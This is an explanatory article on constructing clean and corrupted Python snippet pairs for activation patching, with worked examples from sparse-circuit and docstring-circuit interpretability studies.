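# Building Paired Python Snippets for Activation Patching

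## What does a pair of code snippets do in activation patching?

Activation patching is a method for finding the parts of a neural network that produce a particular output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

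Many patching experiments on language models use short English sentences. Others use pairs of Python snippets that are identical except for a name, a value or a punctuation mark, and whose correct continuations differ for a known reason. How the two snippets differ affects what a researcher can learn from them. Understanding why requires a rough picture of the model's internals.

### Inside the model

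A language model splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or groups of punctuation marks. Each model has its own way of splitting text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

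A stack of layers lies between the tokens and the logits. At each token position, the model carries a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The stream itself does no processing.

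Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It forms a query at the position where it will write, and a key and a value at every position from which it may read. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies across. Which position a head reads from and what it copies from there are therefore separate matters. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) consists of many simple units called neurons and works on one position at a time, transforming what the stream already holds there. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* gives both steps as formulas. In simplified form, following that 2024 paper, one layer updates the vector x at position i like this:

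- x_i ← x_i + Σ_h H_h(x_1, …, x_i), where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads h
- x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

The first formula includes positions up to i and none after it, so information travels only forwards through the text. When two snippets differ in one token, every activation before that token is the same in both runs. ("Activation" covers any of these intermediate values: the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one head, the value of a single neuron.)

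A circuit is a small subset of these components, with their connections, that someone claims to produce a given behaviour. Some researchers take a whole attention head as the smallest unit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used smaller units, namely single neurons and single channels of a head or of the residual stream, and counted each nonzero weight between two of them as a connection. This was practical because they had trained their models only on Python and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

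### One patch, step by step

One of the tasks in that study makes a convenient example. Python accepts a string, a piece of text, between double quotes or between single quotes, but the closing mark must match the opening one. Here is a clean snippet, the original prompt, which stops inside the string:

```python
count = 3
print("done
```

And here is its corrupted snippet, the altered copy:

```python
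count = 3
print('done
```

The second snippet is also valid Python; "corrupted" is just the conventional term. The token that closes the string and the call is `")` for the clean snippet and `')` for the corrupted one. Exactly one token changes, because the tokenizer that Gao and colleagues trained always keeps the opening bracket and quote together, as `("` or `('`. They chose these tokens because a quotation mark alone might end up in various tokens.

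The patch takes three runs, in the scheme of Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

1. Run the model on the clean snippet and store its activations. At the last token, `done`, read the logits of `")` and `')`.
2. Run the model on the corrupted snippet and read the same two logits.
3. Run the model on the corrupted snippet again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the same place in the clean run. The place might be the residual stream at the quote token, just after the first layer. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value. Read the two logits once more.

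With numbers invented for the purpose, the result might look like this:

| Run | Logit of `")` | Logit of `')` | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 14 | −6 |
| Corrupted, with one clean activation | 14 | 9 | +5 |

In the third run, the input still contains `('`, but the model now prefers the double quote. The copied activation therefore carried the information about the quote type in a form that later layers use. If the gap had stayed at −6, the researcher would have looked for that information in other activations.

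Researchers learn little from a single patch, so they repeat the third run for every layer and position. Some outcomes for this pair are certain in advance. Patching anywhere in `count = 3` does nothing, because the clean and corrupted activations there are identical. Patching the quote token before the first layer completely restores the clean output, because it turns the corrupted input into the clean one. Patching the last token after the final layer also restores it completely, because the model computes the logits from that vector. Researchers are interested in what happens between these two points, specifically at which layer the effect moves from the quote token to `done` and which component carries it there. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream, then patching smaller components, and finally testing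 the connections between individual components.

They caution that if copying an activation from the clean run restores the answer, the information passed through that point, but an earlier component may have computed it. An activation from a late layer already reflects everything the earlier layers did with the clean snippet.

Gao and colleagues have described the steps in between for one of the sparse models. At the opening token, the first MLP layer produces a signal they call a quote detector, which is positive for both `("` and `('`, and another they call a quote type classifier, which is positive for `("` and negative for `('`. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key to find the quote, and the classifier as its value, which it copies to the last token. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. If the description is right, a sweep over that model should show the effect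 at the quote token up to layer 10 and at `done` from there on.

The team found the circuit by pruning the model, freezing components at their average activation until they had the smallest set that could still do the task. They then used patching by hand to check their descriptions of the nodes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the circuit still works without the rest of the model and that the model fails without it. The descriptions hold for this task, but Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across ordinary Python code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives each nonzero input weight of a first-layer neuron in this circuit its own description, such as "Inside double-quoted span".

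Gao and colleagues also tried a variant of the quote patch on a dense model, which lacks the forced zeros. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. They prompted with a double-quoted string and shifted the quote type channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. Because the change reached the dense model through a learned translation, this is less direct evidence about how that model works than a patch between two of its own runs would be.

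Patching works in two directions. The table above shows denoising, Heimersheim and Nanda's term for copying a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Terminology varies across the literature. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the terms for patching, and Lincroft and colleagues refer to a source prompt and a target prompt.

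### Why there has to be a second snippet

A simpler experiment would need only one snippet. The researcher sets an activation to zero, a form of ablation, and checks whether the model still closes the string correctly. But one activation can carry many facts. At the token `("`, the residual stream may encode that a string has begun, that a bracket is open, that the code is calling a function, and that the quote is a double one. Zeroing the vector removes all of this information, so if the model then gives a wrong answer, the researcher can't tell which loss caused it.

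With a second snippet, the researcher can change one fact and hold the others fixed, and the fact they change determines what patching locates. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark. A pair of prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" locates the parts that select which attribute of the Colosseum to recall.

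So a patch can detect a component only if its activation differs between the two snippets. In the string-closing circuit, the layer 10 head needs the quote detector to find the opening quote, but the detector is positive in both snippets. To the extent that its value is the same in both, copying it from one run to the other changes nothing, and a sweep with this pair would miss an essential part of the circuit. A corrupted snippet with no quote, such as `print(done`, could reveal the detector, but it would also change more than the type of quote, so the results would be harder to attribute.

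### Why Python suits the method

Good pairs are hard to find in English. For their experiments on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts from an existing dataset, and the model they studied, GPT-2 XL, answered 49.0% of them correctly on average. Restoring the right answer with a patch means little if the model did not give that answer before it was disrupted.

In Python, grammar often determines the next token, as when `while True` calls for a colon. In other cases, the next token depends on an earlier name. For example, `.add` works on a variable that began as `set()` but not on one that began as a string. The docstring task of 2023 uses the same principle. A docstring is the descriptive text inside a Python function, and if it lists the function's arguments in order, the definition above it determines which name comes next. Rules also determine whether an answer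 is correct. Python's own parser rejects `print("done')`, for example, so nobody has to judge the answers one by one.

Researchers can also easily generate as many pairs as they want from a template, which is fixed code text with slots for sampled names or values. Gao and colleagues pruned their models on twenty such two-way tasks, using batches of 64 pairs with snippets of up to 256 tokens.

Neither closing token is certain to come next, because the string could continue with another word after `print("done`. The pair concerns only the choice between the two closing tokens, so the worked example compares their logits and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

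Building such a pair involves four decisions. The first is the task, a completion with one right answer and a plausible wrong one that the model can tell apart. The second is which tokens of the clean snippet to replace and with what. The third is how to align the snippets, which need the same number of tokens, with corresponding tokens at the same positions. Otherwise, an activation copied from the quote in one run may land on a different piece of code in the other. The fourth is the metric to read at the answer position, such as the logits of the two answers or their probabilities. Zhang and Nanda varied the corruption method and the metric on several tasks, including the Python docstring task, and found that these choices could change which components of the same model were identified as important.

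## Which Python completions make usable tasks?

The string-closing pair works because it meets several conditions. The earlier code determines the answer, which is a single token. A particular wrong token is also plausible, but the model usually chooses the right one. One edit to the earlier code makes that wrong token correct. Many Python completions fail at least one of these conditions.

### How tasks fail

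Completing `def __init__(` doesn't work as a task because the next token in ordinary Python is almost always `self`. Editing the class doesn't change that, so the researcher has no differing answers to compare. Completing `total =` often doesn't work either, because nothing in the code determines what comes next and a patch has no right answer to restore.

Sometimes the context does settle the answer, but through a different part than the researcher had in mind, which is harder to notice. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns the type `int` to any variable called `n`, however the program uses it. A researcher who meant to study how a model tracks types would instead find the components that link names to types.

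The code that determines the answer should also come some distance before it. In Gao and colleagues' `else_elif` task, a colon comes next after `else` but not after `elif`. If the prompt stops at the keyword, the last token alone determines the answer. No attention head has to move information from an earlier position, and patching can show only what happens at that one position. In that study's models, a bigram table may be enough to produce the answer. The table adds a fixed score to every possible next token based only on the most recent one, and Gao and colleagues included it so that the sparse weights would not have to memorise which tokens often follow which.

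Answers longer than one token cause a different problem, because the model scores only the next token. Suppose a tokenizer splits `user_id` and `user_name` after `user`. Both answers then start with the same token, so their logit difference is always zero. The researcher would have to add `user` to the prompt and measure the difference at the next token.

The wrong answer matters as much as the right one. The best wrong answer is the token that the model would produce if it lost only the fact under study. After `print("done`, where that fact is the quote type, the best wrong answer to compare with `")` is `')`. If a researcher used `banana` instead, the gap in score would be large, but it would stay large in a model that had lost the quote type and kept only the fact that a string was open. `else_elif` is again a weak task by this standard, because its second answer is anything other than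 a colon. A patch could lower the colon's score in favour of many different tokens, for many different reasons.

In a patching experiment, a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs is a warning sign that the model can't do the task. If the logit difference is +0.2 in the clean run and −0.1 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises it by 0.3 counts as a complete restoration, but an unrelated disturbance could easily cause the same shift.

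Pruning may hide the fact that the full model can't do a task. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the pruning experiments of Gao and colleagues on short English sentences, such as "when mia was at the park, she". It also tested a nonsense version, in which the required next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that gave the required word more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. A small, accurate circuit therefore doesn't prove that the full model can do the task, so researchers have to test the full model first.

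The last condition, that one edit flips the answer, is more about which facts the edit changes than how many tokens it changes. Renaming a variable throughout a function may change a dozen tokens without changing the right answer. An edit can also change too much. `with open("log.txt")` should be followed by `as`, and `f = open("log.txt")` by a new line, but the second snippet both drops `with` and adds a variable, so a patch would mix the two differences.

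### OpenAI's twenty tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote their twenty tasks by hand. Two require the model to copy a name: `class_init`, described below, and `var_swap`, in which the model completes `x, y = y,` with `x`. Two more require it to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Four depend on the delimiters around the current position: single or double quotes, one or two levels of square brackets, a dictionary or a list, and a formatted string (one that can contain variables) or a plain one. In eleven, the answer follows from a keyword or other syntax earlier in the code. The remaining task, `with_open`, depends on what a file name suggests.

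The suite therefore mostly tests short-range syntax. The study's main measure of interpretability is the geometric mean of the number of connections in a circuit across all the tasks. Gao and colleagues report that, by this measure, circuits in their sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than in dense models with the same training loss, but tasks that involve following a name or a value through a program make up only a small share of that average.

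In `class_init`, the model sees a class whose setup function stores each argument under its own name, and has to continue the pattern:

```python
class Box:
    def __init__(self, color, width, height):
        self.color = color
        self.height =
```

The answer is `height`. One way to corrupt the snippet is to change the last line to `self.width =`, which makes the answer `width`. The following table gives possible pairs for seven other tasks. The prompts are illustrations that fit the published descriptions.

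| Task | Clean snippet and answer | Corrupted snippet and answer | Does Python's grammar exclude the other answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lambda_func` | `x = lambda func` → `:` | `def func` → `(` | In both snippets |
| `while_return_true` | `while True` → `:` | `return True` → new line | In both snippets |
| `for_while` | `for item` → `in` | `while item` → `:` | Only in the clean snippet |
| `final_kwarg` | `def f(a=None, b` → `=None` | `def f(a, b` → `):` | Only in the clean snippet |
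| `bracket_brace` | `x = ["a"` → `,` | `x = {"a"` → `:` | Only in the clean snippet |
| `enumerate_range` | `for i, x in` → `enumerate` | `for i in` → `range` | In neither |
| `with_open` | `open("input.txt",` → `'r'` | `open("output.txt",` → `'w'` | In neither |

The last column shows that Python's rules don't determine every completion. `while item in queue:` is valid Python, so the colon is only the more likely continuation in the corrupted snippet of `for_while`. Similarly, after `def f(a, b`, the programmer may still give `b` a default value. In `with_open`, no rule connects the name `output.txt` with writing (`'w'`) rather than reading (`'r'`), so the model must have learned the association from its training data. The less the grammar determines the completion, the more the task depends on what a particular model has learned, and the more carefully a researcher has to check that the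 model has learned the expected pattern.

Some of these pairs would also be awkward for patching. `for i, x in` has more tokens than `for i in`, so later positions don't correspond. This wasn't a problem in the original study, because Gao and colleagues pruned each component at all token positions together and didn't need to match positions between two runs.

The tasks needed two possible answers because each datapoint in the suite pairs a positive sequence with a negative one. A circuit that always gave the same answer would fail on half of the sequences, and one that split its probability evenly between the two answers would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Gao and colleagues required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right token.

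Most of their models have eight layers, a 2,048-dimensional residual stream and a design close to GPT-2's. The training data was synthetic Python generated by two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Ten billion tokens consisted of especially simple and repetitive idioms, and another 25 billion were closer to the full range of Python code. Some of the smaller models were trained only on the simple part. The team hoped that the simple code would make circuits easier to observe in small models, but did not test this. The tokenizer has a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens. A task that suits these models may therefore not suit a model trained on code from GitHub, whose training data is messier and whose tokenizer splits code differently.

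OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the code release for the study, includes sample task snippets in the data file for each circuit. It also has code for running the models and recording their activations, and an interactive viewer for the pruned circuits. The release notes don't list a generator for the twenty tasks, and the researcher who repeated the study had to add the pruning algorithm. Anyone who wants more pairs can infer a template from the samples or write a new one.

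The release covers all the models in the study, including three dense ones trained on the same data, so a researcher could try the tasks on those with ordinary patching. The string-closing circuit has a head in layer 10, although most of the models have eight layers, because it comes from an older model with 118 million parameters, which the team trained with somewhat different methods. The circuits for nested brackets and for tracking a variable's type come from a model with 475 million parameters. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a version of this larger model that runs without the rest of the release.

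### A generator for pairs

The following pseudocode generates pairs for a shorter version of `class_init`. The function `gap` runs the model on a snippet and returns the logit of the first name it receives minus the logit of the second.

```python
TEMPLATE = """class {cls}:
    def __init__(self, {a}, {b}):
        self.{asked} ="""

CLASSES = ["Box", "User", "Order", "Page"]
NAMES   = [30 words that are one token wherever the template puts them]
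MARGIN  = 2.0

def make_pairs(n):
    kept  = {"first": [], "second": []}
    tried = 0
    for cls, a, b in shuffled(all combinations with a != b):
        side = whichever list in kept is shorter
        right, wrong = (a, b) if side == "first" else (b, a)
        clean     = fill(TEMPLATE, cls, a, b, asked=right)
        corrupted = fill(TEMPLATE, cls, a, b, asked=wrong)
        tried += 1
        if gap(clean, right, wrong) > MARGIN and \
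           gap(corrupted, wrong, right) > MARGIN:
            kept[side].append((clean, corrupted, right, wrong))
        if both lists hold n / 2 pairs:
            break
    return kept, (number of pairs kept) / tried
```

Four class names and 30 argument names give 4 × 30 × 29 = 3,480 combinations. The loop goes through them in random order and uses each at most once, so no pair repeats. Drawing names at random each time could easily produce duplicates, and a result reported on 500 pairs would then rest on fewer than 500 distinct pairs.

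The variable `side` balances the answers so that the right answer for the clean snippet is the first argument in half of the pairs and the second in the other half. Without this balancing, a head that always copies the first argument could look like a head that finds the matching argument. Balancing within each pair is not enough to prevent this, because a researcher who patches in one direction reads results from only one of the two snippets.

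The names vary independently of each other and of the class. Otherwise, the template could allow a second rule that gives the same answers as the first. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* demonstrates this with sentences such as "when leo was at the store, mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by finding the gender of the first name, or by finding the gender of the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun.

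Sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules. The full model completed 81% of them correctly, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. The researcher then pruned it 100 times with different random starting points. In 77 runs the circuit reached the target loss, but many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences, which showed that they had only the second rule.

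`var_swap` has a similar ambiguity. In `x, y = y,` the answer `x` is both the name on the left that has not yet appeared on the right and the first name in the line. Adding some lines of the form `x, y = x,`, where these are different names, would resolve the ambiguity, although a programmer would have little reason to write one.

### Filtering by success

The generator keeps a pair only if the model answers both snippets correctly and by a clear margin. Testing both snippets excludes a model that favours `width` regardless of context, which would pass if tested only on the snippet where `width` is right. Guessing is harder to exclude. With a margin of zero, a model that guesses independently on each snippet passes a quarter of the pairs, so a researcher who sees a pass rate of 25% should doubt that the model can do the task.

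It makes sense to use two thresholds where the model could continue in many ways. One of the tasks in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The researcher kept a sentence only if a dense model gave the correct mark a probability above 0.3 and more than 0.8 of the two marks' combined probability. A sentence passes if the correct mark has a probability of 0.35 and the other has 0.05, since 0.35 / 0.40 is 0.875. With 0.35 and 0.30 it fails, because the two probabilities are too similar. With 0.10 and 0.01 it also fails, because the model gives most of the probability to continuing the sentence.

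A circuit found using filtered pairs explains how the model gets the right answer when it succeeds, but gives little information about how often it succeeds, so the pseudocode returns the share of pairs that passed. If 95% passed, the circuit probably describes how the model usually handles the template. If 20% passed, the model may handle most of the template's pairs in some other way, or not at all.

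The pairs that pass may also differ from those that fail. If a model succeeds with common names like `width` and fails with rare ones like `gusset`, the filtered set will consist of common names, and the circuit could include components that recognise those names but play no part in copying itself. Counting how often each name occurs before and after filtering would show whether this has happened.

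Filtering prompts separately for each model also makes circuits harder to compare, because each model gets different prompts and a difference between two circuits may come from the prompts. The researcher who used the full-stop task avoided this by filtering with one dense model and using the same sentences for all models. However, a sparse model may fail on some of the sentences that the dense one passed. Keeping only the pairs that every model passes would solve both problems, but the set would be smaller and easier.

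### Pairs from real programs

Templates contain only the variation someone thought to include. Lucchetti and Guha started from programs that people had written for their own purposes. Python programmers can state a variable's type, as in `s: str`, or leave it out, and the task is to fill in a missing annotation. The Python programs came from a dataset of 5,382 projects. Others came from a public collection of source code and were written in TypeScript, which has similar rules. The programs had passed a type checker, so the programmer's own annotation could serve as the right answer.

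For each model, Lucchetti and Guha collected cases that the model solved. They then edited each program in random steps. A step could rename a function argument, delete an annotation other than the target, rename a type that the program defines, or give a built-in type a new name. None of these edits changes what the program does or which type is correct. After each step they asked the model again, and they stopped as soon as it gave a wrong answer. They made the edits with a parser, so a new name replaced the old one everywhere it was used.

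In one 70-line Python program, the model correctly predicted the type `dict` for an argument called `config`. After Lucchetti and Guha renamed the argument to `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a type it had made up.

The original and edited programs have the same right answer, but the model predicts it only for the original. In the string-closing task, the two programs in a pair have different right answers, and the model predicts both correctly. Comparing the original and edited programs can reveal what the model was relying on, but it does not isolate the representation of one type as opposed to another.

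Lucchetti and Guha did not patch individual activations. They used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. For each layer ℓ they averaged the difference between the two programs over hundreds of pairs, at the last token before the annotation:

v_ℓ = mean over pairs of [A_ℓ(original) − A_ℓ(edited)]

Here A_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. They then added these vectors at five neighbouring layers while the model worked on other edited programs that it had previously got wrong. For TypeScript programs with all four kinds of edit, this corrected 50% to 60% of the answers, depending on the model. Vectors from Python programs worked nearly as well on TypeScript, and vice versa, while random vectors did much worse. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the five models they tested have a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that the edited programs fail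 to activate it.

Using realistic programs makes this finding broader than any single template could support. The test programs have ordinary lengths and structures, and no type occurs more than four times among the 100 cases in each test set. The prompts also included the code after the gap, which the models could use, whereas a template that ends at the answer omits it. The random edits uncovered failures, such as the one with `config`, that a template's author might not have thought to look for.

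But the pairs are consistent with several explanations. Lucchetti and Guha point out that the models had probably seen the original programs in training, but nothing like the edited ones. The steering vector might therefore partly represent the difference between familiar and unfamiliar code. Its success on new programs and across languages does not rule this out, because all the test cases contain the same difference.

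The wrong answers also vary from pair to pair, and some are not really wrong. For example, a model may answer `dict` where the programmer wrote the more specific `Config`, and the program may still pass the type checker. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit type, steering restored the original annotation less often where more of the supposedly wrong answers passed the type checker (correlation −0.69).

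The edits would be the main obstacle to activation patching. One renaming can alter a program in many places, and the model may fail only after several edits, so a researcher could not tell which change an activation reflects. A name like `__tmp0` also usually takes more tokens than `config`, which shifts the position of every later token. Lucchetti and Guha could ignore such shifts because they took activations only from the last token.

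They regained some control by running separate experiments with one kind of edit at a time. When they only renamed types, for example, steering corrected up to 80% of the answers. A researcher who wanted to patch such pairs could restrict them further by allowing only a single edit, choosing a new name with as many tokens as the old one, and keeping only the cases where the wrong answer is one particular token. Each restriction would discard more programs, and the remaining ones would look increasingly like they came from a template.

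## What did the three corrupted versions of the docstring task reveal?

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) based the template for the docstring task on real code. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, they searched a dataset of code for places where a four-layer language model predicted the next token much better than a similar three-layer one. The clearest examples were in docstrings.

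The four-layer model is attn-only-4l, one of several small open models that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. It has no MLP layers, so its 32 attention heads, eight per layer, do all the processing between the input tokens and the logits. It has a 512-dimensional residual stream and was trained on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python. Layers and heads count from zero, so head 3.6 is the seventh head of the last layer. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that grades the evidence for the circuit, wrongly places the circuit in GPT-2 small, a larger model with MLP layers.

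In one common docstring style, each argument has its own line, which starts with `:param` and the argument's name. A prompt can stop just before the third name:

```python
def f(self, load, size, files, last):
    """document string example

    :param load: performance analysis
    :param size: pattern design
    :param
```

The next token should be `files`. On prompts like this one, with random words as names, the model got the answer right about 75% of the time.

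### Making the rival rules fail

At least three rules lead to `files`:

- **Matching:** find the name from the previous docstring line in the definition, and take the name after it.
- **Counting:** on the third line, take the third argument.
- **Exclusion:** leave out the names that have already occurred twice, and prefer the earlier of those that remain.

Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model used both matching and counting to some extent, although either alone would be enough. Counting seemed less robust in a brief check. If they had patched with this prompt, the results could have included both heads that match names and heads that count lines, with no way to tell them apart.

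They decided to study matching, and added names to the definition so that the other two rules would give wrong answers. This is the resulting template:

```python
def rand0(self, rand1, rand2, A, B, C, rand3):
    """rand4 rand5 rand6

    :param A: rand7 rand8
    :param B: rand9 rand10
    :param
```

The right answer is C. As Zhang and Nanda specify in their own experiments on the task, each rand slot takes a random English word that is a single token. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the argument names in the following filled-in example, in which the right answer is `shape`. The words in the docstring's descriptions are illustrations:

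```python
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """garden letter music

    :param state: window bridge
    :param size: silver morning
    :param
```

Here is what each rule predicts for the two prompts:

| Rule | Original prompt | Prompt with added names |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | `files` | `shape` |
| Counting | `files` | `state` |
| Exclusion | `files` | `files` |

With the added names, the rules give three different answers. Matching names and copying by position make the same predictions only on the original version, although Mechanistic Validity objects that they do so on the tested prompts.

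The change made the task harder. The model now chose the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice among the six names. The average logit difference between the right name and the highest-scoring wrong name was only 0.5, which makes the right name about 1.6 times as likely. Heimersheim and Janiak had expected a drop, because the prompt is odd and its answer less clear. A programmer who documents the third and fourth arguments has normally documented the first two as well.

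The added names also leave any counting mechanism in the model running, but ensure that it no longer helps. The mechanism may now raise the score of `state`, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

The template still allows one other shortcut. C is always the second-to-last argument, so a model could be right every time by always choosing that argument. Corrupted snippets can test for this. A model that used only this shortcut would ignore A and B, so replacing them wouldn't hurt its performance.

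### Three corrupted snippets for one clean snippet

Heimersheim and Janiak made three corrupted versions of each clean snippet by replacing only argument names and keeping the docstring's frame the same. The replacement words in the table below are illustrative.

| Snippet | Arguments in the definition | Names in the docstring | Information removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | `files, obj, state, size, shape, option` | `state`, `size` | |
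| Random answer | `files, obj, state, size, price, option` | `state`, `size` | The answer itself |
| Random def | `files, obj, ground, paper, shape, option` | `state`, `size` | Which names come before the answer |
| Random doc | `files, obj, state, size, shape, option` | `ground`, `paper` | Which names the docstring has just listed |

The random answer snippet has its own correct answer, `price`. In the random def and random doc snippets, the names in the docstring no longer occur in the definition, so the matching rule gives no answer. These two snippets remove a fact without supplying a usable replacement, unlike the string-closing pair, where a single quote replaced a double one.

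This suited noising, the patching direction Heimersheim and Janiak used. They looked for places where patching a corrupted activation into the clean run lowered its logit difference. In the discussion below their post, they explained that the two directions can find different heads. If the right answer requires two heads at once, corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't recover it. If either head is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one doesn't break it. They ran their experiments in both directions and published the plots that contained all the information.

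They used 50 prompts for each corruption. They first patched the residual stream at every layer and position to see where the information was, then patched the output of every head at every position to see which heads had moved it. The following table lists the positions where patching the residual stream reduced performance the most. "Def" marks a name in the definition and "doc" a name in the docstring, so B_def and B_doc are the same word in two places.

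| Point in the model | Random answer | Random def | Random doc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | C_def | B_def | B_doc |
| Between layers 0 and 1 | C_def | B_def | B_doc |
| Between layers 1 and 2 | C_def | Comma after B_def | Last `param` |
| Between layers 2 and 3 | C_def | C_def | Last `param` |
| After layer 3 | Last `param` | Last `param` | Last `param` |

As in the string-closing example, the results in the first and last rows were certain in advance. The rows in between show the route each piece of information takes.

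### Replacing C in the definition

With the random answer snippet, the damage was almost the same whether the patch at C_def came before layer 0, 1, 2 or 3. So the model relies on finding the answer in the definition up to layer 3, the last layer. After layer 3, only the last `param` matters, so something in that layer must have copied the answer there from C_def.

Patching heads one at a time had the strongest effects for heads 3.0 and 3.6, both at the last `param`. Heimersheim and Janiak call them argument mover heads, and the heads' attention patterns in the clean run fit that role. From the last `param`, both attend to all the argument names in the definition, but about twice as much to C as to the others. This preference is modest, which agrees with the small average logit difference. Zhang and Nanda later found the same two heads with every corruption method and metric they tried.

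Heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.2 had weaker effects at C_def. The word itself had changed there, so an effect doesn't mean that the head moved information from another position. Head 0.5 is the best example. It mattered at B_def, C_def and B_doc, and changed the logit difference by up to 1.1. But when Heimersheim and Janiak forced each position in this head to attend only to itself, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. The head therefore mostly transforms each token's own vector into a form that later heads use. In a model with MLP layers, an MLP might do this instead.

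Head 2.3 wrote a small amount of useful information to the last `param`, but it attends equally to all the arguments in the definition, without distinguishing the right one. It appeared because the random answer snippet removes two facts together: that `shape` is one of the arguments, and that it comes after `size`. Nanda suggested a pair that would separate them. Instead of replacing C with a new word, the researcher swaps it with another argument, such as rand2:

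```python
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):    # clean
def f(self, files, shape, state, size, obj, option):    # corrupted
```

Both definitions contain the same six names, but matching now gives `obj`. If head 2.3 only collects the names, its output should hardly change, and patching it should have little effect. Patching the argument movers should still have a strong effect. Heimersheim and Janiak listed this test among the ideas they had not yet pursued.

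### Replacing A and B in the definition

The random def snippet keeps the answer in place but changes A_def and B_def, the names the model could use to find it. Patching by position separates the effects of the two changes. Overwriting B_def before layer 0 destroyed the model's performance, while overwriting A_def had only a small effect, so the model mainly uses B_def, the name directly before the answer. The drop in performance also shows that the model doesn't simply pick the second-to-last argument, because that argument is `shape` in both snippets.

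The information about B then moves in steps. Up to layer 1, it matters at B_def. Between layers 1 and 2, it matters mostly at the comma after B, though B_def still has some effect. Between layers 2 and 3, only C_def matters. The vector at B_def still contains information about B in the later layers, but this task no longer depends on it.

Two heads matched these steps. Head 1.4 attends strongly to B_def and writes to the comma. Head 2.0 then attends strongly to the comma and writes to C_def. Heimersheim and Janiak call them fuzzy previous token heads because both attend to the last few tokens and sometimes to the current one. In the filled-in example, they add to the `shape` token the information that it comes after `size`.

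Heads 3.0 and 3.6, the argument movers, appeared again, but for a different reason. The random answer snippet changed their values, and so the word they copy. The random def snippet kept that word but changed the keys they use to find it. In both cases, residual stream patching located the relevant information at C_def before layer 3. A researcher with only one of the snippets would have found only one of the two facts stored there.

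The names in the docstring also showed an effect, although the corruption had not changed them. Heimersheim and Janiak traced it to head 1.2, which attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. When the names in the definition change, those in the docstring are no longer repetitions, so the head's output changes. Normally this output makes the argument movers attend a little less to the docstring, where they might copy B by mistake. Corrupting the head's output at the docstring names had only a small effect, changing the logit difference by −0.12.

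Overwriting the output of head 2.2 with its corrupted version improved rather than reduced the model's performance. A circuit for English sentences was already known to contain heads that work against the right answer, but Heimersheim and Janiak did not investigate head 2.2 further.

### Replacing A and B in the docstring

To use the information attached to C, the model must also identify which name the docstring listed last. The random doc snippet removes the information needed for this but leaves the whole definition intact. Overwriting A_doc had no effect. Overwriting B_doc had an effect until layer 1, and from then on only overwriting the last `param` did, so a head in layer 1 must have copied the name from B_doc to that `param`.

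Head 1.4 also attends from the last `param` to B_doc, the word that came after the previous `param`. A head that attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is called an induction head. Many language models have such heads, which help them continue repeated sequences.

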